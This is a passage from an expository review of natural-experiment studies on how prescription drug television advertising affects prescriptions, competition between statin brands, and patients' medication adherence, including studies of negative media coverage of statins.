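The border design assumes that the two sides would have followed the same trend if their advertising had been the same. Sales visits could violate this assumption if a company sent more representatives to doctors in the same places and months in which it ran more commercials. The estimated effect of the commercials would then include the effect of the visits. Shapiro checked this using records of visits to 2,134 general practitioners and 167 psychiatrists from 2001 to 2003. The number of visits did not rise or fall with local advertising, and adding visits to the model did not change the estimated effect of the commercials. Companies at the time ran consumer advertising and sales visits from separate divisions, which made it hard to coordinate them month by month. Companies may coordinate them better now, and dos Santos's model does not include sales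 visits.

People or doctors might also sort themselves across a border. The fixed effects remove any lasting difference between the sides, but a change that coincided with advertising could bias the estimates. Television markets determine little besides television, so people rarely have a reason to move from one to another. But some market borders are also state borders, where taxes and other policies change too. Shapiro's results were not significantly different when he dropped those borders. The sides with more and less advertising also had similar incomes, populations and numbers of doctors.

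The 2022 study tested whether changes in advertising predicted changes in nine county characteristics, including income, age and death rates. Only hospital beds per person showed a significant relationship, and it was very small. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result is not worrying.

Another check is a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where none should exist. In the 2018 study, local advertising for over-the-counter sleep aids had no meaningful effect on antidepressant prescriptions. The 2022 study tested whether statin advertising affected absence from work and found no relationship. This result is less reassuring because its 95% interval included the effect the study reports for antidepressant advertising.

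The exposure data in all of these studies show how much advertising a market received but not who watched it, and a dollar spent during the evening news may reach more or fewer people than one spent on a late-night repeat. The estimates are therefore similar to intention-to-treat effects, since they include people who never saw a commercial. Some people also pick up stations from across the border or visit a doctor on the other side, which makes the estimated effect too small. Both were uncommon, as fewer than 7% of households relied on an aerial and only about 1% of the areas within which patients travel for primary care crossed a market border.

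Even if the design works perfectly, it measures the effect of extra local commercials on people who already see the national ones. Shapiro found diminishing returns, so the first commercials probably have more effect than later ones. We therefore cannot multiply the 0.3% by ten to predict what would happen if all antidepressant advertising stopped.

Border-county samples also leave out most big cities. In the 2022 study, a tenth of the border counties had more than 126,000 people, while a tenth of the other counties had more than 315,000. City residents might respond differently, although the 2018 study found similar effects at borders near cities and farther from them.

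## Natural experiments from elections and insurance reform

The border studies compare neighbours who happen to receive different amounts of local advertising. Two other studies use events that changed drug advertising for reasons unrelated to patients' demand. The 2008 US elections pushed drug commercials off the air, and a 2006 insurance reform brought more of them.

Both studies use the event as an *instrumental variable*, which is something that shifts exposure to advertising and affects the outcome in no other way. The calculation then resembles the one for a trial in which only some people see the advertisement:

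effect of advertising = change in the outcome due to the event / change in advertising due to the event

Researchers can check in the data that the event changed advertising, an effect called the *first stage*. They must assume that the event affected the outcome only through advertising. They can't prove this, so most of the work in these studies goes into looking for other ways the event could have affected the outcome.

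### Political commercials crowd out statin commercials

Sinkinson and Starc studied statins in 186 media markets from July 2007 to November 2008. Lipitor, Crestor, Vytorin and Zetia were the four branded cholesterol drugs advertised on television in this period. The researchers combined counts of drug and political commercials with the prescriptions of people insured through large employers, and repeated the analysis on a 10% sample of people in Medicare's drug plans.

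Before an election, stations must offer candidates their lowest rates and give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime. Campaigns also often buy premium slots that let them replace commercials already booked by others. Where they do this depends on the electoral calendar and on which races are close. In October 2008, stations in Cleveland ran 8,073 commercials for presidential candidates, and stations in New York ran none. There is no obvious reason for demand for statins to follow the same pattern.

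Political advertising had a clear but modest effect on statin advertising (the first stage). Each 1,000 political commercials displaced about 1.2 commercials for Lipitor and 0.3 for Crestor. In the median market's heaviest month of political advertising, Lipitor lost 9 commercials, or 16% of its total. In the most extreme case, 25,381 political commercials displaced 31 Lipitor commercials, just over half of its total.

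Political advertising displaces all the statin brands at once, so by itself it can't separate the effect of a drug's own commercials from the effect of its rivals'. A second event made that possible. Lipitor's commercials featured Robert Jarvik, the developer of an artificial heart, who was not a licensed cardiologist and whom a stunt double replaced in some scenes. Members of Congress objected that the campaign was misleading. Pfizer, Lipitor's maker, withdrew it in April 2008 and had no replacement ready until September. The two events together create three situations:

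- In a market with few political commercials, people saw the usual statin advertising.
- In a market with many political commercials outside the pause, people saw fewer commercials for Lipitor and fewer for its rivals.
- In a market with many political commercials during the pause, people saw fewer commercials for Crestor only, because Lipitor had none to lose.

Comparing the second and third situations with the first separates the two effects. The regression is

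log(revenue) = β₁ × log(1 + own commercials) + β₂ × log(1 + rivals' commercials) + constants for market, year and drug + error

where the number of commercials is the average of the current month and the previous one, since a patient needs time to see a doctor. The researchers replaced both advertising terms with the values that political advertising and its interaction with the pause would predict. Their preferred version also lets each drug's sales differ before, during and after the pause, so that bad publicity about the Jarvik campaign does not count as an effect of missing commercials.

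### What the statin commercials did

Sinkinson and Starc's study exists in several versions with different estimates. The table compares their 2015 working paper with their 2017 draft, and the intervals are for the draft. The final version, published in 2019, has the same abstract as the draft. Alpert and colleagues cite the final version's elasticity for a drug's own advertising as 0.0761 to 0.1395, the same range as in the draft.

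| Effect of 10% more commercials on revenue | 2015 working paper | 2017 draft | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug's own commercials | +0.76% | +1.4% | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| Rivals' commercials | −0.55% | −1.2% | −2.3% to 0.0% |
| All statin commercials, on unadvertised drugs | +0.23% | +0.19% | 0.01% to 0.37% |
| Own commercials, all Medicare prescriptions | +0.5% | +1.3% | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Own commercials, first Medicare prescriptions | +2.9% | +3.7% | 1.1% to 6.3% |

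The main estimates differ because the 2015 version assumed each drug's sales followed a straight-line trend, while the draft's preferred version uses the three periods around the pause. An ordinary regression on similar data puts the effect of a drug's own commercials at only 0.24% and shows no loss from rivals' commercials. Sinkinson and Starc attribute the difference to competition. If Lipitor's maker advertises more where demand is growing and Crestor's maker responds by doing the same, Crestor's commercials will appear to help Lipitor.

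Unlike commercials for the antidepressants that Shapiro studied, statin commercials took sales from rival brands. This is plausible because statins are close substitutes and Crestor's maker promoted a trial that favoured Crestor over Lipitor for some patients. Statin makers therefore had a reason to advertise defensively instead of relying on their rivals' advertising, as antidepressant makers could. In a simulation in the 2015 working paper, Lipitor's revenue would have been 23% higher if rivals' commercials had not hurt its sales, although the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 61%.

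The evidence for business stealing is weaker than the evidence that a drug's own advertising works. The interval in the preferred version reaches zero, and across all Medicare prescriptions the estimated loss from 10% more rival advertising is only 0.2%. Sinkinson and Starc also make a simpler comparison of Lipitor's sales in markets with and without political advertising. Outside the pause, sales were 9.6% lower where political commercials ran, and during the pause this gap changed by 9.8 percentage points in Lipitor's favour. They attribute the change to business stealing, but the gap would have closed anyway because Lipitor had no commercials for political advertising to displace during the pause. If displacing Crestor's commercials had helped Lipitor, its sales during the pause should have been higher in markets with political advertising, but they were almost the same as in other markets.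 The comparison also doesn't control for time. Lipitor was losing market share as the election approached, so some of the 9.6% gap probably reflects that trend.

Unadvertised statins, most of them generics, gained from the advertising. A simple graph supports this. States held their primaries in different months, and growth in sales of these statins dipped in the month of each state's primary. When the researchers pretended that the primaries had happened a year later, the dip disappeared.

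In the Medicare sample, the effect of advertising on first prescriptions was nearly three times its effect on all prescriptions. A first prescription here means a patient's first for any of the four advertised brands, so some of these patients may have switched from a generic statin. The estimate is therefore better evidence that advertising affects the choice of a new drug than that it brings untreated people into care.

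### How well the election design holds up

The researchers found no sign that drug companies, which knew the electoral calendar, moved their commercials to other months. Political advertising in one month did not predict drug advertising in the month before or after. Companies did not move their spending to local radio or newspapers either. The researchers had no local records of sales visits to doctors for 2008, so they used later data on companies' payments to doctors instead. These payments did not respond to the 2014 midterm campaigns. Leaving out Ohio and Florida, where heavy political advertising was widely expected, barely changed the results.

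The assumption about timing matters more. The elasticity for a drug's own commercials was 0.12 when Sinkinson and Starc measured advertising over the current month only and 0.20 with a one-month lag, compared with the main estimate of 0.14. When they averaged advertising over three months, it was −0.06 and not significantly different from zero. That estimate shows no positive effect, though they describe the change as some attenuation. Averaging over more months may blur the short bursts of political advertising that the design depends on. Even so, the result is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

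### Simulating a ban

Sinkinson and Starc built a model to estimate what a ban on consumer advertising would do. Each patient in the model takes Crestor, Lipitor, another statin or nothing, and may change every month. Advertising can affect whether patients start, which drug they choose and whether they continue. In the model, one additional national commercial leads 40 to 45 more people to start the advertised drug and 12 to 17 fewer to start its main rival. The commercial has almost no effect on people who already take a statin.

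The researchers then simulated 2008 without any statin advertising. In the simulation, 636,500 fewer people start a statin, which reduces the total number of patients by about 2%. Manufacturers lose 3.9 million patient-months of sales, and people who would have been new patients account for 87% of the loss. Most of the lost sales are of drugs that did not advertise, because they had benefited from every brand's commercials and had far more users to begin with. Crestor's sales hardly change, since the simulation removes its rivals' commercials as well as its own.

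The 2015 working paper simulated a ban with a simpler method and reported the uncertainty.

| Drug | Change in quantity under a ban | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crestor | −0.9% | −4.4% to 2.5% |
| Lipitor | −2.6% | −6.1% to 0.7% |
| Unadvertised statins | −4.9% | −12.3% to 1.1% |

All three intervals include zero. The figure of 636,500 comes without an interval and deserves similar caution. It is also a large extrapolation, because political advertising usually removed a small fraction of a brand's commercials for a month or two, whereas a ban would remove all of them permanently. The estimate relies on the assumption that sales depend on the logarithm of advertising, and the data offer little way to test this near zero advertising. The true loss would be larger if the first few commercials matter more than assumed, though the loss in the first year would be smaller if people remember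 old commercials for years.

### A drug benefit for the old, and more commercials for their neighbours

Unlike the elections, the insurance reform increased drug advertising, and the increase was permanent. On 1 January 2006, Medicare began to cover prescription drugs through Part D. Insured patients pay only part of a drug's price, so they buy more drugs and are more willing to try new ones, which makes them more valuable to advertisers. Alpert and colleagues therefore reasoned that companies would add the most advertising in places where many older people live.

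The share of residents aged 65 or over ranged from 8% in the Houston media market to 26% in Fort Myers–Naples, Florida. Television stations can't show commercials only to older people, so younger residents of Fort Myers also saw the additional advertising, but they did not get the new insurance. If they began to fill more prescriptions than people of the same age in Houston, advertising is a likely reason.

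The researchers measured advertising with Nielsen ratings, which estimate how many commercials people watched and are closer to exposure than the spending figures in most earlier studies. They matched the ratings for the 100 largest markets to insurance claims from more than 40 large employers for 2004 to 2010, and limited the sample to people aged 40 to 60. Their main analysis covers 50 advertised drugs for five conditions: depression, diabetes, high cholesterol, high blood pressure and osteoporosis.

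Before 2006, people under 65 saw almost the same number of drug commercials in markets with an above-median share of elderly residents as in other markets. Afterwards, those in the older markets saw about 25 more a year, an increase of 6%. Elderly residents, the likely targets, saw 72 more.

### The equations and the ratio

The study estimates two difference-in-differences equations. The first stage is

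views = β × (older market × after 2005) + constant for each area + constant for each quarter + constant for each condition + error

The second equation, called the *reduced form*, has the same right-hand side but a different outcome:

prescriptions = θ × (older market × after 2005) + the same constants + error

Here β is the number of additional commercials that a person under 65 saw in an older market after the reform, and θ is the number of additional prescriptions. The constants are fixed effects, which serve the same purpose as in the border studies. Another version replaces "older market" with the exact share of elderly residents.

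If the reform affected younger people's prescriptions only through advertising, the effect of one view is

η = θ / β

The table gives the numbers per person, per condition and per quarter.

| | Change in older markets compared with younger ones | Average before 2006 | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercials seen (β) | +0.348 | 4.28 | +8.1% |
| Prescriptions filled (θ) | +0.005 | 0.11 | +4.5% |

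Dividing 0.005 by 0.348 gives 0.014 prescriptions per view, or one more prescription for about every 70 additional views. Dividing the percentages gives an elasticity of 4.5 / 8.1 = 0.56. Alpert and colleagues report 0.54, and the difference is due to rounding.

When the first stage is weak, a small error in θ becomes a large error in η, because the researcher divides θ by a small change in advertising. If something else about the reform had raised younger people's prescriptions by just 1%, the elasticity would be too high by 1 / 8.1, or about 0.12.

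The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval for the elasticity of roughly 0.16 to 0.93. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers grouped their observations by three-digit ZIP code area, while the elderly share, which the design relies on, varies mainly between media markets. A trial that randomises whole markets has the same problem.

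The choice of model matters too. Most of the robustness checks barely change the reduced form, and Alpert and colleagues describe their results as almost identical across several of them. The ratio is less stable, falling from 0.014 to 0.008 prescriptions per view when the researchers allow each area its own trend or drop the years from 2008 onwards to avoid the recession. At the same baseline, the lower figure implies an elasticity of about 0.3.

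### Other ways the reform could have raised prescriptions

Prescriptions in older and younger markets moved together before 2006 and diverged in the first quarter of that year. This timing rules out most explanations unrelated to the reform, such as a gradual change in who lived where. Other consequences of the reform could have begun in the same quarter, and Alpert and colleagues examine three of them.

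Part D gave insurers more bargaining power, which could have made drugs cheaper for younger people as well. This would matter only if prices fell more in markets with older populations. The researchers followed the same products from 2004 to 2007 and found no such difference in either the total price or what patients paid themselves.

Companies may have sent more sales representatives to doctors in older markets. The researchers had no local data on visits, so they tested this indirectly. A commercial reaches a whole media market, but a representative can choose which practices to visit. If visits caused the increase, prescriptions should have risen most in the older parts of each market. In the Tampa market, for instance, the elderly share ranges from 11% to 27% between areas. Across the whole country, prescriptions rose more in older areas. Within markets, the estimated relationship was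 less than a fifth as strong and not significantly different from zero.

This result makes it less likely that sales visits played a large role, but its interval still includes an effect about three-quarters as strong as the national one. The test would also miss extra visits that a company spread evenly across a market. The researchers also checked this against an earlier national study, in which Part D raised consumer advertising five times as much as it raised promotion to doctors. If the two kinds of promotion rose in the same places and worked equally well, visits would account for a sixth of the effect, and the elasticity would fall from 0.54 to 0.45.

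A doctor whose older patients can suddenly afford medicines may start prescribing more to everyone. That should increase the use of both advertised and unadvertised drugs. The researchers therefore compared the ten most used advertised drug classes with the ten most used unadvertised classes, which include diuretics.

| Version of the instrument | Rise in advertised classes | Rise in unadvertised classes | Share of the effect that may not be due to advertising | Elasticity that remains |
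|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older or younger market | 8.2% | 1.3% | 16% | 0.45 |
| Exact share of elderly residents | 6.2% | 2.3% | 37% | 0.34 |

The fourth column divides the rise in unadvertised classes by the rise in advertised ones. Removing that share from 0.54 gives the study's lower bound of 0.34 to 0.45. The rise in unadvertised classes was statistically significant only in the second version, and three of the ten classes seemed to account for it.

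This bound helps quantify a doubt, but it is not a true minimum. It assumes that any change in doctors' habits affected advertised and unadvertised classes equally, although doctors could have become more willing to prescribe newer, expensive drugs in particular. It also doesn't account for sales visits, because representatives have little reason to promote classes that consist almost entirely of old generics. Subtracting both the 37% and the sixth for sales visits would leave an elasticity of about 0.25. The bound also ignores the statistical uncertainty in the 0.54 it starts from. The effect of advertising remains positive after all of these adjustments, but the evidence does not establish its size.

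### Who filled the additional prescriptions

To separate new users from greater use by existing ones, Alpert and colleagues re-estimated the effect with the share of people using a drug for each condition held at its pre-2006 level. Less than a third of the effect remained. They conclude that about 70% of the increase came from people starting treatment and 30% from greater use among people already in treatment, including better adherence.

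A rough calculation from their other estimates gives a similar answer. Before the reform, 6.3% of people used a drug for a given condition in a given quarter. In the version based on the exact elderly share, each additional view raised the number of prescriptions per user by 0.057. Existing users therefore contributed 0.063 × 0.057 = 0.0036 prescriptions per view, of the total 0.017. The remaining 0.013, about three-quarters, came from new users.

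As with statins in the election study, much of the growth went to drugs that nobody advertised.

| Drugs for the five conditions | Prescriptions per person before 2006 | Change in older markets |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised brands | 0.11 | +0.005 |
| Unadvertised generics | 0.04 | +0.006 |
| Unadvertised brands | 0.03 | +0.001 (not significant) |
| All | 0.18 | +0.011 |

Use of unadvertised generics rose by roughly 15%. They gained about as many prescriptions as the advertised brands did, from a much smaller base. On balance, advertising did not draw patients away from generics, which the American Medical Association had feared it would. Some patients may still have switched from a generic to a brand while a larger number started a generic. The study also can't show whether the advertised brands took patients from each other, because the reform raised advertising for all of them at once.

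The size of the generic gain is somewhat uncertain because the cholesterol drug Zocor and the antidepressant Zoloft both lost their patents around 2006, so cheap versions of two heavily advertised drugs arrived at about the same time as Part D. The regression controls for the national growth in generics that followed, but not for faster growth in older markets, which could have happened if doctors there were quicker to switch their patients.

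Alpert and colleagues favor the explanation that a commercial prompts someone to see a doctor, who then prescribes a cheaper drug of the same kind. Insurers may encourage this by covering generic Zocor but not Lipitor. But some of the extra visits end in treatment without drugs, as the USC Schaeffer Center notes, and pharmacy claims don't record these. Someone who visits a doctor after seeing a statin commercial and leaves with only advice about diet is missing from both studies' prescription figures, so these figures understate how many people see a doctor because of advertising.

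## Whether advertising changes medication adherence

In most of the natural experiments, advertising brought new people into treatment. Its effect on how regularly patients take their medicine is less clear and could go in either direction. A commercial for a drug patients already have may remind them to take it, or make them surer that it is worth taking. But the same commercial lists side effects, which may lead them to stop. The randomised experiment by Eisenberg and colleagues measured only intentions, so the evidence on behaviour comes mostly from insurance claims.

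### How new patients distort the average

Adherence is harder to study than uptake because only people who take the drug can be adherent, and advertising changes who those people are. Suppose 1,000 people take a statin and 61% of them have high adherence (a possession ratio of at least 80%). A campaign raises that share by two percentage points among these patients and brings in 100 less committed ones.

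| Patients with high adherence | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Existing patients | 610 of 1,000 (61%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) |
| New patients | none | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Everyone on the drug | 610 of 1,000 (61%) | 660 of 1,100 (60%) |

The campaign produces 50 more people with high adherence and makes no existing patient worse, yet the average falls by a point. In general,

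change in the average = d − s × (a + d − b)

where a is the share of existing patients with high adherence before the campaign, d is their improvement, b is the share among new patients, and s is new patients' share of all users afterwards. Here the change is 0.02 − 0.09 × (0.63 − 0.30), or about −0.01.

Patients who quit distort the average in the opposite direction. Suppose a commercial's warnings lead 100 of the 390 patients with low adherence to give up the drug. If researchers measure each person's adherence only up to the last prescription, those 100 are missing from later data. The average among the remaining 900 is 68%, so adherence seems to have improved even though patients overall are taking less medicine.

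Randomising the advertising would not solve either problem, because although the two arms would be alike at the start, the people in each arm who then take the drug may still differ. It is better to follow only patients who were taking the drug before the advertising changed, and to count those who quit as having no medicine.

### Early studies of statins and antidepressants

Calfee, Winston and Stempski (2002) studied statins with data from 1995 to 2000, the years around the FDA's 1997 guidance. They found no statistically significant effect of any kind of promotion on new prescriptions or renewals. But they found that television advertising increased the proportion of cholesterol patients whose treatment succeeded, and took this as a sign of better adherence. That evidence is weak because patients who took their statins more regularly should also have renewed them more often, and because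 a move to stronger statins could also have improved results.

Wosinska's *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Drug Therapy Compliance* (2005), also on statins, found that advertising's effect on adherence was economically small and spilled over to other brands. It also found that advertising could sometimes lower average adherence, although many industry surveys had suggested that advertising improves it. Advertising may lower the average by bringing in less committed patients.

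The main problem with antidepressants is that patients stop early, about 40% of them within 30 days. *Effects of pharmaceutical promotion on adherence to the treatment guidelines for depression* (Donohue, Berndt and colleagues, 2004) used the insurance claims of 30,621 people with depression to study who received an antidepressant and who took it for long enough. The analysis of duration covered 11,306 episodes of depression in 10,409 people between 1997 and 2000. Patients were more likely to complete treatment when companies were spending the most on consumer advertising for competing antidepressants (odds ratio 1.3, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.62). If 40% would otherwise have completed treatment, that ratio implies a rise to about 46%. Promotion to doctors made no detectable difference.

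In *Relationship of Pharmaceutical Promotion to Antidepressant Switching and Adherence*, Hansen and colleagues studied a similar question using claims data from 2000 to 2004. They followed 5,010 adults newly diagnosed with major depression who had filled an antidepressant prescription. They counted patients as adherent if they had medicine for at least 80% of days and no long gap between refills. The table gives odds ratios for the statistically significant associations.

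| Outcome | Patients | Share with the outcome | Consumer advertising for the patient's own drug | Consumer advertising for competing drugs | Promotion of the patient's own drug to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched drug in the first 90 days | 5,010 | 11% | None | None | 0.61 |
| Adherent in the first 90 days | 4,457 | 40% | None | None | 1.13 |
| Adherent from day 91 to day 270 | 1,772 | 44% | None | 1.62 to 1.66 | None |

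Advertising for competing drugs was again associated with better adherence, this time only after the first three months. Hansen and colleagues found no such association for advertising of a patient's own drug. If commercials about depression reminded patients to take whatever antidepressant they have, which would fit the spillovers that Shapiro found, commercials for their own drug should work at least as well. The result for competing drugs also appeared only when Hansen and colleagues divided spending into four bands, not when they used the amount itself. They tested dozens of associations, so a few would look significant by chance.

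A more serious weakness is that the spending figures were national, so everyone who started the same drug in the same month had the same exposure. The study therefore could not separate the effect of advertising from other changes over time, such as the arrival of generics or new insurance rules. The last row of the table also includes only patients who were adherent in the first 90 days, and advertising may have affected who was in that group.

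### Two natural experiments that disagree

The border study of antidepressant advertising that Shapiro published in 2022 reports no effect on non-adherence.

The 2018 working paper's results were more complicated because it separated past advertising from current advertising. Past advertising affects who starts treatment, while current advertising can remind or alarm people who have already started. Shapiro found that more past advertising was associated with a higher rate of first refills, so patients drawn in by advertising did not seem to quit sooner. Among people who had a prescription the month before, however, current advertising slightly reduced refills, especially for those with the least to gain from treatment. Warnings about side effects could explain this, though insurance claims don't record why someone stopped. In a summary of the working paper, Shapiro adds that advertising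 did not make patients more likely to abandon a full course of treatment. Since the published version reports no effect, the small reduction in refills is not strong evidence that commercials discourage patients from continuing treatment.

Alpert and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from the Medicare reform, which increased drug advertising most in markets with many older residents. They calculated the medication possession ratio of people aged 40 to 60 in each quarter. They measured it by condition rather than by brand, so a patient who switched from Lipitor to a generic statin still counted as adherent. They added leftover pills to the new supply when a patient refilled the same drug early, but assumed the leftovers went to waste when a patient changed drugs.

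The table shows how much more adherence rose in older markets than in younger ones after the reform. The intervals are approximate because they use rounded standard errors.

| Years in the analysis | Share with high adherence | 95% interval | Extra medicine per user per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | +0.4 percentage points | −0.2 to 1.0 | 0.5 days |
| 2004–2007 | +0.8 points | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.6 days |
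| 2005–2007 | +1.2 points | 0.4 to 2.0 | 1.1 days |

The shorter periods leave out the recession, when the mix of workers in the data changed. The researchers dropped 2004 because they began following each patient at the first prescription in their data, which makes nearly everyone look adherent in the first few quarters. They argue that this should affect older and younger markets equally. If so, dropping 2004 should not matter much, but it raised the estimate by half, though the difference may be due to chance. Dropping 2004 also leaves only one year before the reform to check whether adherence in the two groups of markets moved together.

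Alpert and colleagues put the elasticity of adherence with respect to advertising views at 0.09 to 0.25, depending on the sample. The upper figure comes from the version that uses the exact share of elderly residents in 2005–2007, in which one additional view per quarter raised the share with high adherence by 3.3 points from a baseline of 56%. With an average of 4.28 views per quarter before the reform, the elasticity is 0.033 × 4.28 / 0.56 = 0.25. At that elasticity, people would have to see 40% more commercials for adherence to rise by 10%. The same calculation gives about 0.06 for the simple comparison of older and younger markets over the whole period, and that estimate is not statistically significant.

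The estimated effect was larger when the researchers excluded everyone who started treatment after the reform. The next table uses the exact elderly share and all the years.

| Effect of one additional view per quarter on the share with high adherence | All patients | Patients who started before 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured up to the last prescription | +1.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Counting patients who stopped as non-adherent | +1.6 points | +3.0 points |

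The 3.0-point figure is the most informative of the four because it excludes new patients and includes those who quit. Its 95% interval is about 1.4 to 4.6 points. It suggests that advertising helped existing patients refill on time and stay in treatment.

### How adherent are the patients whom advertising draws in?

Alpert and colleagues used the gap between 1.7 and 2.2 points to estimate the adherence of people who started treatment because of advertising. The calculation has four steps.

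1. Before the reform, 61% of patients had high adherence. Adding 2.2 points gives 63.2% for existing patients.
2. Adding 1.7 points gives 62.7% for all patients, including the new ones.
3. The share of people using a drug for a given condition rose by 0.1 points from a baseline of about 6%, so the new patients made up about 1.6% of users.
4. If x is the share of new patients with high adherence, then 0.627 = 0.984 × 0.632 + 0.016 × x.

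Solving this gives 32%, the figure Alpert and colleagues report. They conclude that people who start treatment because of advertising are about half as likely as existing patients to have high adherence.

However, the calculation appears to mix two units. The 2.2 and 1.7 points are effects of one additional view per quarter, but the 0.1-point rise in drug use is the total change in older markets, where people saw only 0.35 additional views. According to the study's other estimates, one additional view raises drug use by 0.3 to 0.6 points, so new patients would make up 5% to 9% of users. Using those shares in step 4 puts high adherence among the new patients at 53% to 58%. The study's separate calculation for cholesterol drugs alone gives a similar figure of 58%.

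The new patients would then be only somewhat less adherent than existing ones. Even that is uncertain, because the calculation depends on a half-point difference between two estimates that each have a standard error of at least 0.6 points. Leaving out everyone who started after 2006 also removes people who would have started anyway, as well as those who responded to advertising. If commercials improve adherence more among long-standing patients than recent ones, the estimate would rise even if advertising had drawn in nobody with poor adherence.

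The adherence rate matters for the argument that advertising attracts people who do not need the drug. If only a third of the patients it attracts take the drug regularly, much of the additional spending is probably wasted. If more than half do, they look much like other patients.

### Why the natural experiments might disagree

Low statistical power may explain much of the disagreement. In the Medicare study, the elasticity of prescriptions is 0.54, and the elasticity of adherence is between a sixth and just under half of that. Shapiro's elasticity for new antidepressant prescriptions is only 0.031. If adherence responded in roughly the same proportion, its elasticity would be 0.005 to 0.014. Raising advertising by 10% would then increase a high-adherence share of 61% to at most 61.1%, a change that a study could easily fail to detect. If so, the two studies differ mainly in how strongly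 people respond to advertising in general. Low power does not explain why refills fell slightly in Shapiro's working paper.

The studies also measured different things. A patient who collects a 30-day packet every 40 days has a possession ratio of 75%. If the patient starts collecting it every 37 days, the ratio rises to 81%, which crosses the threshold for high adherence. A study of whether patients refill at all, or complete a course, might record no change. Commercials could lead patients to refill a little sooner without affecting how many quit, though the Medicare study suggests that they affected both.

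The type of drug may matter as well. Statins and blood pressure drugs are usually taken for life, and patients feel no different if they miss a dose, so a reminder may be useful. With antidepressants, guidelines recommend treatment until symptoms improve, and some patients are right to stop. Depression was one of five conditions in the Medicare study. When Alpert and colleagues analysed cholesterol drugs separately, one additional view per quarter significantly raised the share of existing patients with high adherence, by 1.4 percentage points. They published no separate estimate for antidepressants, which would be the most direct comparison with Shapiro's.

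Alpert and colleagues stress that the reform caused an unusually large and permanent increase in advertising. For any one condition, though, the increase amounted to about one additional commercial every nine months for the average viewer under 65. People aged 40 to 60 probably saw more, but reminders this rare are unlikely to make a forgetful patient take a daily pill. Advertising might instead work by convincing patients that the drug is worth taking, which would need fewer repetitions.

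The reform may also have improved adherence in some other way, such as by changing doctors' habits. Alpert and colleagues used unadvertised drug classes to check their result on the number of prescriptions, but not their result on adherence. A small improvement among patients on long-term medicines is therefore plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on one study. There is little reason to expect any improvement for antidepressants.

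### When the message is unfavourable

Bad publicity has a clearer effect on adherence. In October 2013, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published two articles critical of statins, one of which suggested that side effects might outweigh the benefits for people at low or intermediate risk of heart disease. By March 2014, most of Britain's national media had covered the dispute. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (Matthews, Herrett and colleagues, 2016) examined patients' statin use in records from general practices that cover about 7% of the British population.

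They used an interrupted time series, the method Law and colleagues used to study US commercials in Canada. They compared the months before October 2013 with the months after March 2014, and counted a patient who received no new prescription within 28 days after the last one ran out as having stopped.

| Outcome | No earlier heart disease or stroke: odds ratio (95% interval) | Earlier heart disease or stroke: odds ratio (95% interval) |
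|---|---|---|
| Stopped a statin | 1.11 (1.05 to 1.18) | 1.12 (1.04 to 1.21) |
| Started a statin when eligible | 0.99 (0.87 to 1.13) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Among patients with no earlier heart disease or stroke, about 8% of prescriptions lapsed over the study period, so an odds ratio of 1.11 means a rise of roughly 0.8 percentage points. The increase disappeared after six months. It was larger among older people. It was also larger among patients who had taken statins for more than a year, with an odds ratio of 1.23 compared with 1.10 for the rest. These patients may have felt safer about stopping because the event or diagnosis that led to the prescription was further in the past.

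The coverage may have deterred some people from starting statins even though the study found no change in starting. Patients without heart disease counted as eligible only if a doctor had recorded a high risk score, and doctors recorded fewer scores after the coverage. The people most worried about statins may have avoided the assessment, which would have left them out of the data.

Matthews and colleagues found no change when they repeated the analysis with glaucoma drugs, which people also take for years to prevent harm, or when they ran it as if the coverage had happened a year earlier. These checks make a general change in prescribing unlikely, but cannot exclude another event that affected only statins in those months. If the coverage was responsible, about 219,000 extra people in the United Kingdom stopped taking a statin in the next six months. The researchers estimate that this would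 cause about 2,200 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years if two-thirds of the patients soon restarted, and 6,400 if none did.

A more sudden shock came in Australia on 24 and 31 October 2013, when the science programme *Catalyst* told viewers that doctors had overstated the benefits of statins and played down the harms. Nearly 1.5 million people watched each part. *The crux of the matter* (Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues, 2015) used weekly pharmacy records for 191,833 statin users, most of them older or on low incomes. The number who stopped rose by 28.8% in the week of the first broadcast (95% interval 15.4% to 43.7%), but the rise faded and was over after 18 weeks. Before the programme, about 1.8% of users stopped each month, so even the peak affected a small minority.

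Pharmacies filled 2.6% fewer statin prescriptions (1.4% to 3.8%), and the number was still lower eight months later. A brief rise in stopping can have a lasting effect because some people who quit do not restart. Prescriptions for stomach-acid drugs, which a similar population takes, did not change. The fall was 6.0% among people who took no other heart or diabetes medicine and 1.9% among those who took diabetes medicine. Some of the first group may have had little to gain from a statin, but people with diabetes usually have a high risk of heart disease. Schaffer and colleagues also noticed a 2% fall in statin prescriptions, which lasted a year, after a news story in March 2012 linked statins with diabetes and dementia.

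These effects come from news coverage, so we cannot infer from them how patients respond to drug commercials. *Catalyst* devoted two broadcasts to arguing against statins, whereas a commercial states the risks within a message that favours the drug. Viewers may also trust a journalist more than a company selling the drug. A favourable message of equal strength would probably have a smaller effect, because a patient can stop a medicine alone and on impulse, while taking it more regularly requires a lasting change of habit.

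The two studies make it plausible that the warnings in drug commercials could lead some patients to stop taking their medication. That possibility will matter more if the FDA requires longer warnings. Commercials by lawyers seeking clients injured by a drug would allow a closer test than news does, because they are paid, repeated and negative. Where lawyers buy local airtime, researchers could compare refills on either side of a television market's border.

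## How large the effects are on a common scale

The natural experiments' estimates of advertising's effect on uptake vary even more than their estimates of its effect on adherence. The estimated effect of 10% more drug advertising ranges from 0.3% more new prescriptions to 5.4% more prescriptions, partly because the researchers measured different things.

Two older studies used national sales data instead of a natural experiment. *Demand Effects of Recent Changes in Prescription Drug Promotion* (Rosenthal, Berndt and colleagues, 2003) used monthly data on five drug classes from August 1996 to December 1999. *The Impact of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising on Pharmaceutical Prices and Demand* (Dave and Saffer) covered four classes from 1994 to 2005. Their results are in the table with those of the other studies.

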